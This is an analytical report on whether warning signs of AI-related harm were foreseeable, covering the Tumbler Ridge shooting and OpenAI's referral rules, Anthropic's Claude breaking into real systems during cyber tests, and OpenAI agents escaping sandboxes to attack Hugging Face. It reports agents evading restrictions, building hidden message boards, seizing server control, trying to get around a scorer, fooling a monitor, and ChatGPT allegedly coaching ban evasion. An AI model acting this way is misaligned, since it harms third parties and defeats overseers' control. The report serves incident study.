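On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and an educator at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) reported that the company's automated system had flagged extensive activity describing gun violence scenarios.

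About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The managers decided against it. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police.

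She added that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. Its revised rules allow for the possibility that a dangerous user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town in a public letter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

Neither the apology nor the new rule shows that the danger was clear in June 2025, because Altman and O'Leary both knew about the shooting when they wrote. A looser rule will catch more future attackers, but it will also send the police to more people who would never have attacked anyone. O'Leary wrote, however, that OpenAI had started changing its rules several months earlier, which suggests that at least part of the revision came before the shooting and was not made in hindsight.

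The employees who wanted to call the police are better evidence, because they formed their view before anyone knew the outcome. If the reports are accurate, competent people saw a possible threat of real violence in the chats. But their colleagues disagreed, and it would help to know how often the same employees had wanted to report users who then harmed no one.

### Allegations about the chats

In September 2026, Mother Jones published an article by Mark Follman about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. Follman said he had reviewed significant portions of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the article itself does not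 describe its sources.

Follman alleges that the attacker opened a second account and told the chatbot about the ban, and that it advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. A later media report, described in Joveski's (2026) *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, alleges that ChatGPT also advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories.

These allegations raise serious questions about how ChatGPT behaved, but much of the material can't be used to judge OpenAI's June 2025 decision about the first account, because it comes from later conversations on the second. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. Follman asked whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged it, and the company declined to answer. If they had flagged it, OpenAI had a second warning, about someone who had already evaded a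 ban.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders failed to act on safety staff's recommendation to contact the police, and that a warning to local authorities could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI said it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

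One of the lawsuits on behalf of victims alleges that OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). To judge how worrying that label should have been, a court would need to know how many other accounts received it and what their users went on to do.

The lawsuits might reveal those records. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

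### The missing numbers

Calculating the predictive value of OpenAI's warnings would require knowing how many accounts its staff had reviewed for violence, how many they had banned or referred to the police, and how many of those users later hurt someone. Comparing the old rules with the new ones would require these figures from before and after the change. OpenAI does not appear to have published them for either period.

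OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation. Neither figure includes cases in which OpenAI itself decided to warn the police about possible violence. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, has called for companies to publish yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police.

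In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told OpenAI to reassess the messages it had flagged over the past year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Altman told him that this was already under way. The results would show how many more people OpenAI would have reported to the police under the new rules. Finding out what those people had done since would also give a rough estimate of the rules' predictive value. No results seem to be public.

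A source familiar with OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that flagged accounts make up a tiny fraction of activity on ChatGPT. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million users, so a false-alarm rate of 0.001% would flag about 8,000 harmless people. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms".

A staff discussion may be a better sign to count than an automated flag. About a dozen employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, and some of them wanted to call the police. Such discussions were presumably much rarer than flags. If OpenAI's staff had 20 of them in a year and one of the users went on to kill, the predictive value would be 5%, and a ban alone would look like a weak response. If they had 2,000, it would be 0.05%, and the managers' decision would be much easier to understand. Nobody outside the company can say which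 number is closer to the truth.

The share of attackers whose accounts were flagged in advance is also unknown. Mother Jones describes other attackers who allegedly used ChatGPT, including one who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI said it identified an account believed to be his after learning of the attack, which suggests that nobody at the company had acted on it before.

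Counting false alarms will get harder as OpenAI refers more people to the police. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which led to his arrest. He would be a false alarm in a simple count because he killed nobody, although the report may have saved her life. But to count him as a success, we would have to assume that he would have gone through with it. The same problem affects the foiled terrorist plots that Erik Dahl studied. Accounts that OpenAI flagged under its old rules but did not refer would make a better sample, since the police had less chance to change what happened.

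### What the police already knew

Other organisations besides OpenAI had evidence about the attacker. According to the Wall Street Journal article in the AI Incident Database, police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Mother Jones reports that she had been hospitalised involuntarily and had posted violent and extremist content online. The Decoder reports that she had allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall.

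A second sign from a separate source can raise the odds considerably. In the invented example, a flagged user's odds of attacking were 1 to 1,250. If the police had also removed guns from that user's home, and this was 20 times as common among attackers as among other people, the odds would rise to about 1 to 62. Multiplying the odds by 20 assumes that the two signs are unrelated, both among attackers and among other people. But a person in crisis is more likely to show both, so the true increase would probably be smaller.

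In this case OpenAI had the chats and the police had the history of visits, much as different American offices held different parts of the evidence before Pearl Harbor. A referral would have brought the two together. It is hard to know whether it would have prevented the shooting, because the police had already returned the guns they took, and the attacker used different ones. German also pointed to many cases in which police failed to respond properly to a report.

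### Anthropic's search of its own records

AI companies can count harmless cases more easily when the possible source of harm is their own software, because they keep records of what it does. After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its past security tests for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

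In these tests, Claude had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but someone had set up the test environment incorrectly and left the connection open. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

The harm occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate doesn't show how often the signs or conditions that led to the harm were present. If the internet connection was open in most of the runs, Claude hardly ever misused it, but if it was open in only ten, Claude misused it more than half the time.

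Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of records that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The wider search included many kinds of records besides security tests, so the even smaller rate of seven in 481 million would be meaningless.

The wider search also shows that a broad sign can be weak evidence of a serious incident. A first scan looked for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. Only seven, or about 1 in 1.3 million, belonged to the serious incidents. The scan was a sensible way to narrow the search, but it produced too many results for an engineer to treat each one as a warning.

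The finding of no further cases is only as reliable as the model that did the reviewing. Anthropic found that one type of monitor it had tested would have missed the malicious package, because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as a simulation. But the wider search found that incident again, along with the other three, which is some reason to trust its results.

Anthropic's experiments come closer to measuring predictive value. It built a similar exercise that Claude could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world because the exercise was a simulation. Still, the results suggest that a harm can be very rare across all tests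 but common under particular conditions. An engineer who knew that a test had those conditions would have had good reason to expect harm.

The researchers also reran parts of the original incidents. In one of them, an experimental model had identified its target as real and stopped the attack. Anthropic at first cited this apparent good judgement as grounds for cautious optimism. When the researchers restarted the model from various points in the same run, it usually carried on attacking. Only these reruns showed that the original outcome was misleading. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments for the same reason.

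Before the break-ins, Anthropic had reported milder versions of the same behaviour. In one business exercise, for example, a model called price-fixing unethical and then talked itself into doing it. These cases look like early signs of the break-ins. To judge how clear they were, Anthropic would need to know how often its models rationalised their conduct in this way without anything worse following, which has not yet been counted.

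### When to act on a sign that is usually harmless

A sign's low predictive value is a good reason not to assume the worst about everyone who shows it, but a sign that is itself a violation still justifies action. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified the first three incidents the next day. It didn't need to estimate how often an open connection leads to a break-in, because the connection was not supposed to be there.

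OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge account worked in the same way, since the company only had to decide that the user had broken its rules. Calling the police also required a judgement about what the user might do next. But a ban does little to protect anyone from a user who can open another account or go to another chatbot. A Canadian law-enforcement source told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its corporate risk.

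Low predictive value is also a weak excuse for inaction when it is easy to find out more. Suppose trained staff read more of the chats of the 10,008 flagged users in the invented example. If they correctly keep 7 of the 8 attackers on the list and clear 99% of the harmless users, about 107 people remain, and the predictive value rises from 0.08% to about 6.5%. A second check, using different information such as police records, might leave 6 attackers and 5 harmless people. Anyone still on the list would then be more likely than not to be an attacker. Each check has to add information, so rereading the same messages would achieve much less.

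OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process of this kind. Automated systems flag an account, trained staff examine it in context, and a few cases get a deeper investigation before OpenAI decides whether to notify the police. Even then, the company may know nothing about the user beyond the chats. Threat-assessment teams, which combine mental-health and police expertise, can also talk to the person's family or school, and often do so before deciding whether the person is dangerous.

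Every check has drawbacks, some of which fall on the people under suspicion. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police contact can cause. With a 1 in 1,250 chance of an attack, checking every flagged user is worthwhile if an attack is more than about 1,250 times as bad as one check, assuming the check would prevent it. Having a trained employee read a few more pages of chat easily meets that standard, but sending armed officers to the homes of 10,000 people, some of them in a mental-health crisis, might not.

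## What OpenAI had seen before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around similar restrictions in late May and in June. The company later published a detailed chronology, which lets readers compare what its staff knew at each stage with what investigators worked out afterwards.

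### The tests and the break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and use security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

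Agents needed software packages for their work, so OpenAI let them download these from an internal server called Artifactory. The server could reach the internet, and agents found ways to go online through it and to leave each other messages on it. They ended up running their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloading four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The company published OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary, on the same day. Together they give this sequence:

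| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI says its staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message asking other agents for help | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
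| 4 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | On 5 July, responders found the administrator-level break-in |
| 8 July | Got back online and built a new message board | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the tests, and on 20 July they made the connection to Hugging Face |

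### Five questions to ask about a warning

Every event before 11 July looks like a warning now. Five questions help in judging how clear each one was at the time:

1. Did anyone record it before the outcome?
2. How specific was it?
3. What else could explain it?
4. How often did the same thing happen without harm?
5. Who knew about it, and could they act on it?

### E-mails about monitoring

The earliest known warning came from two OpenAI employees. Months before the intrusion, they e-mailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In the newspaper's account, reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible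 so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures.

Reporters saw the messages, so this warning does not depend on anyone's memory. It also described a real gap, because OpenAI had software that read its agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct but was not running it on the July tests. As the Times describes them, though, the e-mails were about missing supervision and did not predict that agents would attack another company. They may not have concerned the same tests, since the executives were discussing a release and the model behind most of the intrusion was for internal research only.

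Executives had been hearing complaints about security for years. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes staff who told top leaders and the board, even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Leaders who had heard many such complaints may have learned to discount them, just as the false alarm in Israel in May 1973 made the warning that October less persuasive. This is an inference, and it is generous to those leaders, because a complaint about unmonitored tests is easy to distinguish from one about spies.

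These e-mails reached people with the authority to act, but OpenAI has not shown that word of the sightings in May and June did. If the account of the reply is right, the executives understood the request and put the schedule first. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article, reports a company spokesman's response that OpenAI takes every security report and concern seriously.

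### What a team saw in late May

OpenAI has not said which team saw the message board in late May, what it wrote down or whom it told. System logs date the agents' actions to the minute, so those actions certainly came before the intrusion. It is less clear what the team thought of them at the time. OpenAI calls the internet access "disallowed", but it chose that word in August, and the team may have described it differently in May.

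The team saw that a barrier had failed, but nothing it saw pointed to Hugging Face. The logs do contain activity involving Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credentials to look for a file it needed, and on 26 May other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI does not say that the team noticed either incident. In hindsight both look like precursors to the July break-in, but the company has found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to it.

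Both sightings could be explained innocently. Some experiments in the same research environment had permission to go online through a controlled service, and OpenAI trains its agents to work together using an official tool. An engineer who saw agents online or exchanging notes might have assumed that someone had misconfigured an experiment, though no public evidence shows that anyone did.

It is also unclear how common the behaviour was. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. Because they said this after the intrusion, they may have learned it from the investigation. If they already knew in May or June, they had watched agents build the boards repeatedly without visible damage, much as NASA's engineers had watched shuttles return safely with damaged O-rings.

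The team may not have had the power to stop an experiment. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests the old rules were vague.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks which services on a network will answer it. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

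Their advice matters more than any other decision in the chronology, and OpenAI doesn't explain it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains none of its employees' reasoning.

The most likely explanation is that a test of hacking ability produces traffic that looks like an attack, because the task is to attack software. Staff who dealt with alerts from such tests may have become used to tracing each one to an evaluation and closing it. This is only an inference, and it explains the alert better than it explains what the responders found. OpenAI had given each agent a particular target and meant it to work alone, so a shared message board and a route into the wider network were not part of the exercise. Once the responders had found these, the fact that it was a hacking test was a much weaker reason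 to carry on.

The finding was specific enough to act on, because it identified the evaluation, the server and the misconduct. An engineer could have paused the run that day without knowing what the agents would do next.

But the responders probably missed the most serious development, which was that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI writes that when responders investigated again on 5 July, they "this time" found evidence of that control, which implies that they had not found it on 27 June. If so, the staff who gave the advice knew about a message board and some probing, but not that agents controlled the server.

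The advice would be easier to judge if we knew how often hacking tests set off this kind of alert, perhaps every week, and how often responders who followed up an alert found agents from separate tasks working together. Such a finding was presumably much rarer than the alerts, so even if the alerts rarely pointed to a real problem, that would not excuse ignoring the finding. OpenAI has not released either count or said whether the on-call staff consulted anyone more senior.

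### The outage and the restart

Agents kept control of the server for another week. Late on 4 July their activity overloaded it, and the next day responders discovered that the agents had administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and told JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Responders brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

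This response counts against the claim that OpenAI ignored the signs. But the company seems to have treated the episode mainly as a server flaw. It concedes in its summary that it did not yet understand the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed, although responders had identified a message board eight days earlier.

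Rebuilding the server wiped the message board, but OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, so someone could probably still have read the messages. Similarly, American analysts could have worked on the Japanese naval messages they had intercepted but not decoded.

The rebuild could not remove what the research model had learned. OpenAI trained that model during the weeks when agents had a message board and a way onto the internet, and its investigators later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. A leader who knew this would have had good reason to expect the agents to try again on a clean server, but one who thought the problem was a software flaw would have expected the repair to work.

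For a day or so it seemed to work. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so anyone at OpenAI who checked that afternoon would have seen evidence that the barrier was holding.

OpenAI told METR that 26 June was the first time a model had gained administrator control of Artifactory, so staff had no similar break-ins, harmless or harmful, to compare it with. Repetition may have dulled their reaction to the port sweep, but it is harder to say that it dulled their reaction to this sign.

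### From the restart to the discovery

The earliest run in METR's records began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet about three hours later, and by the next evening they had built the message board they later used to plan the attack. OpenAI reports no alert between 5 and 19 July. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident.

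Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted detection uncovered it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

That enquiry is useful evidence because OpenAI made it before anyone there knew the answer. The people who sent it apparently thought their company might be a victim. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had restarted hacking tests after agents broke into one of its own servers, yet these people did not suspect the agents when they heard about an attack on another company. Either the connection was far from obvious, or the people who could have made it were not the ones who contacted Hugging Face.

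The alert of 19 July concerned odd activity on OpenAI's own systems, and staff saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had come across OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

### What investigators found only afterwards

Graphs in OpenAI's report look like an obvious warning. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. Unauthorised messages did not become much more common overall, but serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

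Nobody is known to have seen these graphs before the intrusion. Investigators produced them later by reviewing the reasoning and actions in millions of agent runs, using monitors tuned to recognise this behaviour. The raw records existed in May and June, but the trend became visible only after somebody decided what to count.

The graphs also come from a model that OpenAI already knew had gone wrong. To learn how well rising rates of probing predict a break-in, investigators would need the same graphs for models that never broke into anything, and OpenAI's report doesn't include them. The misleading signs in Boettiger and Hastings's collapsed populations are one reason for caution. Another is that, according to OpenAI, all current leading models cheat on tasks. OpenAI does give a plausible mechanism for the trend, which is that training rewarded some of the misconduct, so the trend may well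 be a real signal.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to cheat. OpenAI could have used its list of unsolved tasks to identify these agents and, unlike the graphs, the list would not have required new monitoring software.

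### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary that they "should have". The "should have" wording appears in a passage on incident response, just after OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it handled early signs of misconduct contributed to the intrusion.

The company has not explained the difference. In the technical report, it says it is focusing on technical lessons and still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may have avoided judging its staff there.

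Neither sentence identifies the signals. The technical report describes both what staff saw, such as the port sweep, and what investigators reconstructed later, such as the trends in training. "Should" is fair for what staff saw, but it makes less sense for what was reconstructed later, unless OpenAI means that it should have been monitoring more closely.

OpenAI also does not say that an earlier response would have prevented the break-in. The evidence supports Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates what the company wrote.

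Pausing the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs and used a separate flaw. Cutting the sandboxes off from Artifactory altogether on 5 July, as OpenAI did on 20 July, would probably have prevented it, but would also have held up other research that needed software packages. Leaders would have had a much stronger case for accepting that delay if they had known about the message board.

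### What the outside inquiry covered

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the incident. Their report is the main independent source on what the agents did and why, but it provides little evidence about what OpenAI's staff should have recognised beforehand.

OpenAI set the study period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded events in May. It gave the researchers about 1,300 records of individual agents, nearly all from 7 July or later and only one from before the rebuild. That record confirms that agents on different tasks were already using a message board on 26 June. The study's terms also excluded the training that produced the behaviour, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly about the agents' behaviour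 and how the company had compiled the data. The terms did not require them to examine why the on-call staff gave the advice they did on 27 June.

The inquiry also had limits within its scope. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out that the agents had misled it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check the claims in it.

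People at OpenAI spotted the agents' activity in late May and again on 27 June. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that OpenAI missed several chances to spot it, which is not quite right for those two occasions. They also call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The most serious limit for judging foresight is that everything known about how people at OpenAI reacted comes from the company's own account, written after the outcome.

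### How the three views fare

On this record, nobody could reasonably have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in the form it took. Even afterwards, investigators describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. The agents believed that a scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the approved way, and they spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI was not using. To predict the attack in June, someone would have had to guess that hundreds of agents would attack a company because they were wrong about how their work would be scored.

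The scale was also hard to foresee. About 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 joined the attack, but OpenAI mentions only one agent in describing the board activity its team saw in May. The outage on 4 July was a better clue, since bringing the server down took a great deal of activity.

Wohlstetter's argument therefore holds for the particular attack. It is weaker for the general kind of harm, agents escaping their restrictions and using systems without permission, because the events of late May and June were minor instances of it. If her argument applied, there should also have been good evidence at the time that the agents would stay contained. Possible examples include the earlier models that had given up at the same barrier and the repaired server that seemed to hold, but OpenAI hasn't released a document showing that anyone relied on this evidence before the intrusion.

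The view that people knew and failed to act fits the executives' reply to the e-mails best. It may also fit 27 June, when staff had specific information and could have acted on it by pausing just one run. It does not fit the leaders who approved the restart, if OpenAI is right that they had not heard about the message board.

The claim that necessary information was missing is more convincing for the restart. Erik Dahl argued that prevention requires precise information and a decision-maker willing to use it. In early July, some OpenAI staff had fairly precise information, but others were making the decision. Kahn's version of the claim, that nobody had collected the evidence, applies only in part, because OpenAI had the logs and the preserved messages but was not running the monitors that might have drawn attention to them.

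The on-call staff's notes from 27 June, if they exist, would be the best evidence on the remaining questions. If the staff wrote that agents often built message boards and that this had never led to anything, Vaughan's account of NASA would be the closest match. If they asked to stop the run and a manager refused, the critics' case would be strongest. If they saw only what they expected from a hacking test, Wohlstetter's explanation would apply to the people who had the best view of the agents before the attack.

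## What the records show in four other AI incidents

OpenAI's chronology is unusually detailed, but it covers one company over a few months. For four other incidents, there is enough evidence from beforehand to ask the same five questions. They are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018, OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025, and the sexualised images of real people that the chatbot Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26.

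These four cases are a selective sample. All ended badly, and each became notorious enough for journalists, regulators or the company to publish what had happened beforehand. Worried employees also leave more evidence for reporters to find than contented ones do, so well-documented incidents probably contain more warnings than most. Four such cases cannot show what share of all AI incidents was predictable.

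### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at teenagers, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Motherboard reported that within 24 hours it was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline, and two days after the launch Peter Lee, a company executive, apologised in the Microsoft blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Microsoft had some reason to expect a better result. In 2014 it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China, where millions of young people exchanged messages with it daily, according to a newspaper report quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Users had never subjected XiaoIce to the kind of abuse that Tay received. By Lee's account, Microsoft had also built filters for Tay and tested it with varied groups of users.

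The contrary sign was the frequent abuse on Twitter, which any user could see. No internal warning about Tay seems to be public. A commentator in The Loop's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) called the outcome entirely predictable, but he wrote four days after the launch, when he already knew what had happened.

XiaoIce's record was weak evidence about its successor, Tay, because it came from different people using different services. XiaoIce would probably have had the same peaceful two years in China whether or not Twitter users were going to attack Tay. Microsoft could have recognised this before it launched Tay.

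Lee wrote that Microsoft had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". Fortune (2016) noted that he did not say what the oversight was. His wording resembles Governor Blanco's defence that nobody had expected the New Orleans levees to fail in the way they did. Microsoft had clearly expected some abuse but missed one method, and outsiders can't judge how hard that method was to foresee without knowing the details.

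A cautious company could have released Tay to a few thousand people first, or paid staff to try to make it say vile things. Either precaution would have been reasonable given what everyone knew about Twitter, even if nobody could have predicted the specific attack.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

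The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard unless that would avoid the crash altogether. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

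Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, had e-mailed seven executives and lawyers, including the head of the self-driving unit. The Information later published the 890-word e-mail in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He added that such accidents had happened nearly every other day in February, and that several operators did not appear to be properly vetted or trained (quoted in Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*).

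According to MyJoyOnline, Miller's e-mail also described a car that drove along a pavement for several metres, and another that avoided a collision only because a vehicle in the next lane swerved. He complained that senior managers left the logs of such events unread for days or weeks. He wanted Uber to cut its fleet by up to 85% and stop testing after every accident. According to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), he also asked for a second person in each car. Uber had removed the second person the previous autumn, which allowed it to run more cars.

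Uber's own figures were more reassuring. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode since September 2016, and none of the cars had hit a pedestrian. In 33 cases another vehicle had hit the test car, and in two more passers-by had vandalised stationary cars. In one of the remaining two, the test car had hit a bent bollard. In the other, it had hit a parked car after the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle.

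These records are hard to reconcile with Miller's e-mail. Damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 cases in February, whereas the 37 incidents average about two a month. Miller may have included damage from manual driving, which the list leaves out, but nobody has publicly explained the difference.

The safe trips are also limited evidence that the cars were safe. Even at an average of one pedestrian hit every 17,000 trips, the cars would have had about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 trips without hitting one. Some of those trips probably took place while Uber still had two people in each car, so they provide little evidence about the safety of having one.

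The most specific warning was in Uber's disciplinary records. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on using phones. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine and retrained the rest. These violations were minor instances of the inattention that contributed to Herzberg's death. Uber usually checked in-car video only after someone reported a possible violation, so it probably missed others.

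Nobody could have picked out this operator from those records. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no disciplinary record and had recently earned a performance award. But Uber only needed to know that some operators stopped watching the road. The NTSB points to research showing that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and get worse as it becomes more reliable. So the long run of uneventful trips that reassured Uber may also have made its operators less attentive.

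Uber also knew about the danger of people crossing away from crosswalks. It trained operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Yet its software did not account for them.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. State bodies had collected no safety information from the companies testing cars, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, so they could not have noticed the pattern themselves.

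No public document shows what the recipients of Miller's message did in the five days before the crash, so it is unclear whether Uber ignored him. Five days was too short to retrain hundreds of operators, but Uber could have stopped the tests, as it did the day after the crash. The stronger criticism is that Uber had known for months that operators were using phones and still checked on them only occasionally. If Miller was right about the unread logs, Uber did less than the NASA engineers in Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance, who analysed each damaged ring before accepting it.

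Miller's e-mail is also the best evidence in these four cases that someone could see the problem without hindsight. Before the crash, Miller had asked for a second person to be put back in every car. Uber made that change when it resumed testing in December 2018, and the NTSB thought it helped to correct the weaknesses behind the crash.

### The GPT-4o update

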